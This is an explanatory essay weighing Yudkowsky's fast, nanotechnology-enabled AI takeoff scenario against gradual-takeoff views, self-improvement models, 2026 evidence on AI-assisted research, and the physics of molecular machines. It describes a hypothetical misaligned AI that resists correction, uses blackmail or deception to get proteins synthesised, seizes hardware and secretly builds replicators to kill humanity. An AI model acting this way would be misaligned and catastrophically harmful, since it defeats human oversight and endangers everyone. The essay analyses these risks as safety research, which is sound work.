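# Should a fast, nanotechnology-enabled AI takeoff drive AI safety strategy?

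## What is the fast nanotechnology scenario?

The fast nanotechnology scenario is a hypothetical account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. In it, an AI of roughly human ability improves its own design until it far surpasses the best human experts, works out how to build machines molecule by molecule, and uses them to kill everyone on Earth before any government or company can react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the scenario's two best-known versions, in a 2008 book chapter and a 2022 online essay.

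Yudkowsky's scenario combines two older ideas. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", which most writers now discuss as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research better. The engineer K. Eric Drexler later developed the idea of molecular manufacturing, in which nanoscale machinery builds products by guiding molecules into exact positions. In the combined scenario, self-improvement produces an AI with superhuman design skill, and molecular manufacturing gives that AI a way to act on the physical world.

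If events could run this quickly, people would have no chance to learn from a first disaster, so they would have to finish the important safety work before the dangerous AI existed. If AI advances over years instead, they could watch weaker systems fail, pass laws and improve their methods. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 over which case to prepare for.

In either case the danger comes from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explains the problem with a possibly apocryphal story. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It passed all their tests but failed the Pentagon's, because the researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy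 days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, training an AI to bring about smiling human faces might give it a goal that tiny molecular smiley faces satisfy just as well, and nobody would notice until the AI was able to make them. Programmers can correct such a fault while they are cleverer than the AI. After that the AI may resist correction, and Yudkowsky expects that it would probably win. It could be dangerous without hating anyone, because human bodies are made of atoms that it could put to other uses.

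### The 2008 version

The chapter starts from recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky compares to the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942, adding graphite and uranium one layer at a time. The reaction did not grow on its own until each fission set off, on average, slightly more than one further fission, after which it doubled every two minutes. An AI might likewise improve slowly until it crossed a threshold. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, it then takes "weeks or less" to reach superintelligence, meaning that it is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work.

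Such a mind might also think very quickly. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and nerve fibres carry signals at about half a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky's chapter concludes from figures like these that physics permits a brain a million times faster than a human one. Such a brain would experience a subjective year every 31 seconds.

One objection is that a fast mind would still have to wait for slow human hands. Yudkowsky answers with a thought experiment in which a civilisation is locked in a box and can affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Its inhabitants would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms. Molecular machinery would be an attractive route because its elementary operations are fast (he cites Drexler's analysis of manipulators that perform over a million per second)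 and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts from which it could copy itself.

In the route he then imagines, the AI learns to design proteins that perform chosen functions. It orders the corresponding DNA by email from commercial laboratories and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to receive and mix the products. The mixture forms a primitive machine that accepts outside instructions. This machine builds a better one, and so on, until the AI has general molecular manufacturing.

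Yudkowsky puts the turnaround "on the order of a week", counted from when the AI first becomes able to solve the protein problem. The estimate therefore leaves out all the self-improvement that came before. To solve the problem as he sets it, the AI must start from a desired function and design a protein that performs it among many others in a wet, crowded mixture. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program, predicts only the shape a given protein folds into, and Yudkowsky has said in later discussion that it did not solve this problem.

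Yudkowsky hedges the whole passage in the chapter. Before telling the story, he warns of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Afterwards, he says that a mind that experienced that week as more than 19,000 years might find something better, but he does not know what.

He states the general aim with more confidence. He calls it "rapid infrastructure", meaning any way of acting on the world quickly and on a large scale. Once an AI has it, events move at the AI's speed, and people have lost before they finish thinking that they should act. Even a small lead over rivals would then give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. In another of his examples, one AI solves the protein problem three days before a competitor, obtains nanotechnology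 six hours before it, and uses those six hours to shut down the competitor's research.

### The 2022 version

Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" tells a shorter version of the story with a different ending. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) As before, an AI with internet access places an order with a commercial supplier, and a person mixes the products without knowing that an AI is behind the request. This produces a crude first factory, which builds the more advanced machines that Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a long critique of the scenario, takes its title from that name. In this debate, "diamondoid" covers any stiff, strongly bonded material like diamond, although chemists reserve the word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. The "bacteria" are microbe-sized machines that copy themselves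 using sunlight and common elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and stay hidden until a timer triggers them, killing everyone on Earth within the same second.

That second covers only the strike. The essay gives no figure for how long the AI would need to prepare it, and readers who remember only the ending can easily assume that everything before it was just as sudden.

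The two versions also differ in the AI's main advantage, which is speed in the 2008 version and secrecy in the 2022 version. In the 2008 version, the AI rearranges matter for its own purposes, openly or not, and people die as a side effect because they are too slow to stop it. In the 2022 version, the AI could spend months building a hidden arsenal and still take humanity completely by surprise, so its machines can be slower than in the 2008 version, provided that nobody notices them.

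### Hours, days or weeks

Yudkowsky defined "fast" as "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades" in a late 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The posts are collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" is slang for a sudden rise in an AI's ability. This timescale covers the AI's gain in ability, after which he expected the AI to deliver nanotechnology soon. Both supporters and critics often describe the scenario as a matter of hours, but hours are the short end of his range, and he did not say that everything from the first capable AI to extinction would happen that quickly.

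Some steps in his scenario are even shorter. He asks readers to imagine a successful AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. But in a comment he allowed "some number of years" to first bring an AI up to the critical point.

Hanson doubted that even a week would be enough. He mocked the idea of a "week-old box" that has done nothing visible except order a few proteins by mail, yet knows enough to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied on 11 December 2008, in a list of his positions. He still thought it likely that the rise would be quick by human standards, but wrote that his core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would survive a rise that took two years. He measured time in sequential computing operations. By his figures, a processor of that time could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> in a week, 10<sup>17</sup>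 in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and he considered that whole range narrow.

Later writers have given the claim shorter or longer timescales. The critical essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines foom as a jump from the capability of one human to that of human civilisation in "only days or hours". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives Yudkowsky's range as a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Alexander's summary fits the texts best. An objection to a rise within hours counts against the short end of what Yudkowsky expected, but not against the two-year version, which he considered sufficient.

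### What "fast" can mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff, also called a "hard takeoff" or "foom", lasts hours to months, too short for institutions to adapt while it is happening. A gradual takeoff, which many authors call slow or soft, takes years, and less capable systems change the world before the most capable arrive. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens once it does.

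The word "fast" runs three properties together, and arguments about takeoff often go astray because the people arguing have different ones in mind.

Elapsed time is the simplest measure of takeoff speed. It is the number of days or years between two levels of AI ability, and it determines whether there is time for a legislature to pass a law or a laboratory to repeat an experiment.

AI ability might rise smoothly through every intermediate level, or it might jump from useless to overwhelming when some last component is added. A smooth rise can still be extremely fast. Once started, the reaction in Fermi's reactor doubled at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky notes that it would have doubled every tenth of a second without the small share of neutrons that are released late.

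Takeoff scenarios also differ in whether one project pulls ahead of all others. In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky called this "local" versus "global" takeoff, and it divided him from Hanson at least as much as speed did. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between competitors, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and others that narrow it, such as information leaks and shared standards. He argued that farming and industry produced much less lopsided winners than earlier transitions because knowledge of them leaked. Speed and locality are separate questions, since the whole world economy could in principle speed up enormously with no single project in front, and one project could pull away over a fairly long time. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret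 for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

The nanotechnology scenario depends heavily on one AI getting ahead, and on its abilities growing too quickly for people to notice and respond. It does not require a sudden jump in ability. Smooth progress would still leave people little time to respond if it took an AI from harmless to lethal in two weeks.

### Measuring takeoff by economic growth

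Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the best-known advocate of the gradual view, proposed a measurable definition. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the intervals could overlap, even a fast takeoff would count as slow, because in a growing economy any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year interval in which it at least doubles.

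Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be fast. Doubling the world economy in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. At its usual rate of roughly 3 per cent, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano has compared his slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, and he grants that people could easily fail to cope with it. He disagrees with the fast view mainly about what the world will be like when the most powerful AI arrives. He expects weaker systems to have transformed it already, whereas the fast view expects a decisive lead to emerge while the world still looks fairly ordinary.

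Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects that economic growth is the wrong thing to measure. He argues that the important date for safety is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and that this could come well before growth picks up. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, plus years of building factories and displacing established firms. A single very capable system might be enough to take over a government, or just to persuade its leaders to ignore the people raising the alarm, even if it were very expensive to run. Kokotajlo imagines one that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and neutralises its opponents, while the economy still goes on to pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. He compares this to European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but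 growth in world output became conspicuous only around 1850.

Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that would help people before the point of no return: warning shots (smaller failures to learn from), AI systems that differ from one another, widespread alarm, progress spread over many projects, and a world already visibly in upheaval. He concedes that this definition is much less precise, and that his arguments show only that growth and danger can diverge, not that they will. Christiano's definition is still better for settling a bet. But Kokotajlo's objection is hard to answer in this scenario, because an AI that built its weapons in secret within weeks would barely affect measured economic output before it used them.

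### The five links

Taken apart, the scenario is a chain of five claims.

1. Rapid self-improvement: an AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence before others can match it or stop it.
2. Design with little experiment: it works out functioning molecular machines mostly by thought and calculation, with few of the failed trials that human engineers need.
3. Manufacture through existing services: it gets the first machines made by commercial laboratories and unwitting helpers, with no factory of its own.
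4. Rapid multiplication: the machines are replicators, meaning that they build copies of themselves from their surroundings, and their number doubles quickly enough to matter worldwide.
5. A strike faster than any response: the machines kill everyone, or put the outcome beyond human control, before anyone can organise a defence.

Self-improvement depends on software and computing power, the machines on chemistry and physics, and manufacture and defence on how suppliers and governments behave, so evidence for one link is weak evidence for the next. Even if each link had a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of about 33 per cent. Yudkowsky's own warning about detailed stories rests on this arithmetic. Strength in one link can also make up for weakness in another. Good concealment makes up for machines that multiply slowly, and a more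 capable designer might get by with worse laboratories.

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky calls this chain his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone if nothing in its goals held it back, and *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* presents it under the same label. He offers it as a minimum, not as a forecast. A superintelligence could do at least this much, and probably something more effective that no human has thought of. He chose nanotechnology as the illustration because he believed that earlier analysis had established what such machines could at least do. The 2008 chapter similarly said that an AI that finds one path blocked will look for another. On this reading, showing that diamondoid bacteria cannot work would rule out one example, but Yudkowsky's more general claim, that a powerful enough mind with a channel to the outside world will find some route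 to overwhelming force, would have to be judged on other evidence.

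## Could an AI improve itself to decisive capability within hours?

Both sides of this debate accept that an AI able to do AI research will speed it up. They disagree about how much each improvement helps with the next. If each improvement helps only a little, progress slows as the easy discoveries run out. If it helps a lot, improvements arrive faster and faster until physical limits stop the acceleration, and at some point the AI would reach decisive capability, meaning enough ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

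### The case for a sudden jump

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky calls the central quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Just as a company can invest its profit in machines that earn more profit, an AI could use its intelligence to find better algorithms for thinking, then use those to find better ones still. Ordinary technological progress leaves the human brain out of this loop. Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, but the engineers have not become cleverer at anything like the same rate. Yudkowsky expects the curve of progress to change shape once the AI doing the research is also what the research improves.

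Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Within a few million years, natural selection roughly tripled the brain size of our ape ancestors, producing a species that could reach the Moon. If the returns to better brains fell off steeply, later improvements should have required far more time or selection pressure than earlier ones, but he sees no sign that they did.

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky also argued that when a process feeds its output back into its input, most strengths of feedback make it either die out or grow explosively. Growth at a pace that suits human institutions requires feedback within a narrow range between the two, and he saw no reason why AI should fall in that range.

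Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that takeoff could be very sharp even without recursive self-improvement. He doubts that today's leading systems, large language models that learn mostly by predicting human-written text, will become superintelligent. He thinks that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that an AI built on such an algorithm could need very little computing power. His evidence is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts and can learn a profession from a few years' experience.

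Byrnes also argues that useful weaker versions might not come first. A language model is useful early because it copies what people already know how to do. A system that has to work everything out from its own experience can't do that, so it looks like a toy until it learns nearly as well as a person. By then, he thinks, it has most of what it needs to become much more capable. He guesses that getting from a version that seems irrelevant to a superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research.

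Thirty person-years is a year's work for a team of thirty, so Byrnes makes a better case that decisive AI would come as a surprise than that it would emerge within hours. Nobody has found the algorithm, despite decades of searching. But his argument is hard to dismiss with data on current systems, because it concerns a kind of AI that those data do not cover.

### The case for many small steps

Hanson argued in 2008 that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, each useful in a particular setting. He expected minds to be similar, relying on a large stock of knowledge and special-purpose tricks rather than a small core that makes everything else possible. If so, a lone AI project would have to out-invent the rest of the world without the improvements that everyone else was making and trading.

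His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse, early hypertext and shared on-screen editing in the 1960s. Engelbart planned a form of recursive improvement, in which these tools would make his staff better at inventing the next ones. The tools were many years ahead of their time, but the laboratory never pulled far ahead of its competitors. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak, because a mouse helps people record and share ideas but doesn't improve the brain that has them. The reply is fair, but in making it he concedes that a recursive loop can exist without producing a decisive lead.

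Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. If the work is valuable and many people are trying, they will already be using the slightly worse one, and the step to the next will be small. He also has an answer to the evolutionary evidence. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so when that ability became useful, easy improvements were available. AI developers constantly select for useful ability, so they leave fewer easy improvements behind. This answer is weaker for differences among people, because John von Neumann's brain was about the same size as anyone else's and evolution had been selecting humans for something closer to technical skill.

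Yudkowsky can accept that a slightly worse system always comes first. Each stage of Fermi's reactor was only one layer smaller than the next, yet no stage before the last sustained a reaction. He and Christiano disagree about whether an AI just below the threshold for self-sustaining improvement would be nearly as useful as one just above it, or nearly useless. Christiano's position is stronger for AI that works alongside people, because human researchers already keep AI improving. An AI that does a tenth of their work speeds up progress somewhat, and one that does half speeds it up more, with no threshold to cross first.

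Yudkowsky and Christiano have tested their views against each other at least once, by forecasting whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16 per cent chance, and Christiano gave it 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one on the pace of progress, but it favours Christiano on whether progress comes in sudden jumps, because a DeepMind system had reached the silver standard a year earlier.

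Broader measurements show a similar mixture. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. So a new method mattered a great deal, and it made the existing curve steeper.

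### A model of the feedback loop

A small model makes the disagreement about returns more exact. Let *S* be the level of AI software, and let *R* be all the research that anyone has done on it so far. Suppose that

*S* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

so that every doubling of cumulative research doubles software *r* times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and does it at a rate proportional to *S*. Software that is twice as good then gets through research twice as fast.

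To double software once, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. The next doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last one, but the AI now works at twice the speed. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time that each doubling takes, compared with the one before:

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>−(1 − 1/*r*)</sup>

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long, and software grows exponentially. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each takes less time, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

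Suppose the first doubling takes one month, or about 730 hours. If *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the doubling time falls to an hour after about 57 doublings. If *r* = 2, the ratio is 0.71, and this takes about 19 doublings.

The total time is the sum of the doubling times. For *r* = 2, that is 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 and so on, or about 3.4 months. For *r* = 1.2, it is about nine months. The early doublings take up nearly all of that time, and the total can't fall below a month for any value of *r* because the first doubling takes that long.

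The end of the climb would be much faster. With *r* = 2, once a doubling takes an hour, all later doublings fit into the next three and a half hours, however many there are. Someone who noticed the AI only on its last day would see something very like Yudkowsky's scenario. But by then software would have improved by a factor of about half a million over more than three months, and the AI would probably have passed the decisive level well before the final burst.

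### What the simple model leaves out

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, built a fuller version of this model. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define *r* in the same way, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. They measure software by its usefulness as labour, so a doubling is any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. But their formula for the doubling time has a second parameter, *p*:

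2<sup>−*p*(1 − 1/*r*)</sup>

Doubling the amount of research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^*p*, and the simple model is the special case in which *p* is 1. Davidson and Houlden put *p* at about 0.3, partly because researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results. Research also needs chips to run experiments, and their model holds the supply of chips fixed. With *p* at 0.3, doubling the labour speeds progress up by only 23 per cent.

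The effect on the worked example is large.

| *r* | *p* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings until one takes an hour | Time for the whole climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 57 | 9 months |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 19 | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 190 | 29 months |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 63 | 10 months |

These figures also weaken Yudkowsky's argument about the narrow band. Only one exact value of *r* gives steady growth, as he says, but a loop that misses it can still take a long time to explode or die away. With *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, software has to double twenty times before its doubling time halves.

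Software improvement also has limits, because no algorithm could make a pocket calculator do expert research. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI able to automate AI research will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of the most efficient possible training. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and they suppose that training such an AI takes about 10<sup>28</sup>, a gap of about four orders of magnitude, give or take two. They then add 4 to 10 more because training could improve on human learning, for example with far more data and better teaching material. They call this the most uncertain part of the model. The largest historical efficiency gain they cite is two orders of magnitude, over three years.

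In their model, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so progress stops accelerating long before it ends. In the middle of their range, the limit is roughly 75 to 90 doublings of software away. If *r* starts at 2, it falls to 1 by the halfway point, and from then on the doublings get longer. If the first doubling takes a month, the fastest takes two to three days when *r* starts at 2 and a little over three weeks when it starts at 1.2, both far longer than an hour.

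Much depends on *r*, but there is little evidence for its value. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this figure to about 4 because better training also makes a model more capable, and to account for improvements made after training. Then they lower it because the number of chips for experiments will no longer grow, because researchers will have no new scale of hardware to exploit, and because returns tend to worsen with time. Their final estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60 per cent chance that progress speeds up at all. Each adjustment is partly a guess, and several are large enough to move the estimate across the critical value of 1.

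The equations also favour the explosion by assuming that more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, at a constant rate of exchange. If some discoveries strictly require experiments, progress has a maximum pace, however many brilliant AI researchers there are. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for example, doubt that such a feedback loop would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress.

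Finally, a better algorithm does nothing until somebody trains a model with it. In one variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, each time the pace of progress doubles, the AI uses one doubling of software to halve the length of training runs. This hardly changes their results over a year, but it would change them a great deal over an hour. To fit into an hour, a three-month training run has to become about 2,200 times shorter, which uses up eleven doublings that would otherwise have made the AI more capable.

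### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden estimated probabilities by running the model many times, drawing each parameter from its range. Each run begins when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess that this alone makes software progress 8 times as fast as in recent years, with a range of 2 to 32 times.

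They give about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress then fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years do. For four months or less, the chances fall to about 40 and 10 per cent. A "year of progress" means the progress made in a recent year, with more chips and better software each contributing about half. Three such years separate GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, from the first ChatGPT. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of remaining improvement or a major change in how AI works.

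An outcome in the upper part of this range would be dramatic. Based on a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, six years of progress could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

The estimate comes closest to hours when every quantity is set to the end of its range most favourable to speed. With a thirty-twofold initial speed-up, *r* at 3.6 and *p* at 0.6, and ignoring training runs, the first doubling takes nearly three days and the whole climb about eleven. The first eight doublings take ten of those days, and the rest happen on the last day. So the equations allow explosive progress on the final day, but only if every uncertain quantity has its most favourable value and new models take no time to train.

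### How much AI research AI already does

Until 2026 nearly all of this was theory. There is now some direct evidence, most of it from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, messages and documents for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, from no AI to full autonomy. "Leading", the level just below full autonomy, means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work,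 up from under 1 per cent in February, and no work was rated fully autonomous.

A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is fast, even if Claude judged its own work generously. It is also the kind of intermediate stage that Christiano expected and that a Fermi-style threshold would not produce. But the figure can mislead as a measure of speed, because if the tasks that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

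The same caution applies to code. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, considered how an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic's researchers produce affects their research output. If coding used to take half their time and the new code is as good as the old, a standard economic formula gives 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times as much research per person.

METR then tried to measure the result directly, with a small team that spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration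 over the next year. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

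AI systems did much worse on open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who graded the output, rejected both results.

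Engineering has changed quickly. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Two failures on open-ended questions, by models that have since been replaced, are weak evidence about 2027. But they do suggest that people were still supplying many of the ideas in 2026, and a self-improvement loop that has to wait for people cannot run in hours.

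### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, makes the supply of ideas central to its model of takeoff, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model separates coding from "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Once AI writes all the code, further improvements in coding add little, because the company is waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually happen when taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

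In the model's median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In 38 per cent of the simulations, the doublings get faster. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30 per cent in under a year and 60 per cent in under three years.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate training runs explicitly, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its simulations. Brendan Halstead, a member of the project, also allowed for delays that simplified models leave out, since real research has many stages that have to happen in order. He therefore set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

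After METR published its assessment, the group's expectations changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. They now all think that an AI able to replace every human AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

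There is some reason to doubt these numbers. In its 2025 model, the group moved its median date for automated coding three to five years later. In its 2026 update, it shifted its expectations back toward earlier dates, largely because of one report with its most important evidence removed. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting. But he also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Christiano has always argued that progress would be smooth, which is compatible with it being very fast.

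These forecasts concern months and years. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that extreme intelligence explosions may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, so the lack of a forecast of takeoff within hours does not settle whether one could happen.

### What hours would require

An AI whose software doubles every month improves by about 1 per cent in ten hours. It could reach decisive capability in that time only if it was already very close. Its makers would then have had a slightly weaker version to study for some time, even if they did not understand what it could do.

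To improve greatly within hours, an AI would need improvements that take effect without long training runs, perhaps because it could edit its own workings directly. It would need to test ideas in minutes, or judge them so well that it hardly needed tests. It would also have to start far below the limits of software, or its progress would stop too soon to matter. Even in the most extreme of the three futures Anthropic has sketched, which The Decoder describes as full recursive self-improvement, computing power still limits the pace.

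More hardware would relax that limit, and in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario an AI spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, extra chips allow both more AI researchers and more experiments. Five thousand times as many chips would make research about 170 times as fast, cutting a one-month doubling to between four and five hours. If the work divided perfectly among the new machines, a three-month training run would take less than half an hour.

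An AI that already fills a leading company's data centres cannot do this, because the world does not have five thousand times as much hardware. If its owner had a twentieth of the world's suitable chips, seizing all the others would make research about six times as fast, cutting the doubling time from a month to about five days. A small program on a few machines would have far more room to spread. Improvement within hours is therefore most plausible for the kind of AI Byrnes describes, which needs little computing power and comes from a discovery nobody has yet made.

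## Are self-replicating molecular machines physically possible?

However intelligent an AI became, it could build only what physics and chemistry allow. The fast nanotechnology scenario requires machines that copy themselves. Whether such machines are possible depends on what else they have to do.

Bacteria are replicators that already exist. Inside a bacterium, molecular machines called ribosomes read genetic instructions and link amino acids into proteins, including those in new ribosomes. The whole cell is about a thousandth of a millimetre long and copies itself from simple nutrients.

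A bolder claim is that a replicator could be much more capable than a bacterium, perhaps tougher, faster, or able to build a wider range of things on command. Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" depend on this claim. Natural selection works through small changes, each of which usually has to be useful at the time, so it has probably missed good designs that an engineer could reach directly. This is some reason to believe the claim, but it doesn't show how much better than a bacterium a replicator could be.

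The most ambitious claim is that diamond-like nanofactories could exist. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, possibly small enough to fit on a desk, that turns simple hydrocarbons such as propane into products with every atom in its planned place. One of those products could be another nanofactory. The group, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started informally in 2000, hoped to eventually build a nanofactory.

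A nanofactory's owner supplies it with feedstock, electricity and cooling, whereas a free-living replicator such as a diamondoid bacterium would have to find its own materials and energy in the atmosphere. Either could turn out to be possible without the other. An AI with nanofactories might not need free-living replicators, since the factories could multiply in hiding and then produce weapons that do not copy themselves.

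### Drexler's design

Drexler set out the engineering case for nanofactories in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book based on his MIT doctoral thesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and collide at random. In Drexler's proposal, a machine holds a reactive molecule and brings it to a chosen spot on a workpiece, usually in a vacuum, to form a chemical bond. This process is called mechanosynthesis. It prevents most unwanted reactions because the molecule touches only its intended partner. It also speeds up the wanted reaction, because the machine keeps the two molecules together at the right angle while they vibrate against each other trillions of times a second.

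Heat is the main threat to this kind of control. It keeps every part of a machine in random motion, and a tool that wanders too far at the wrong moment will bond to the wrong atom. A stiff arm wanders less than a floppy one. If *s* is the arm's stiffness, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, the typical displacement of the tip in any one direction is

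*σ* = √(*kT* / *s*)

Suppose a reaction tolerates a positioning error of 0.05 nanometres, about a third of the length of the bonds in diamond. At room temperature, thermal vibration typically displaces the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by 0.02 nanometres, and the tip strays too far about once in 70 tries. Making the arm four times as stiff halves the displacement and cuts the error rate to about one in a million. Cooling the original arm to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, has almost the same effect. Because errors fall so steeply as stiffness increases, Drexler wanted to build with diamond-like materials, which are among the stiffest known.

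Small machines also work faster. An arm one metre long whose tip moves at one metre per second takes a second to sweep through its own length, while an arm a millionth as long takes a millionth of a second at the same speed. Each stroke handles much less material, but the arm weighs less in the same proportion, so a kilogram of tiny arms processes about a million times as much material per second as one large arm of the same weight.

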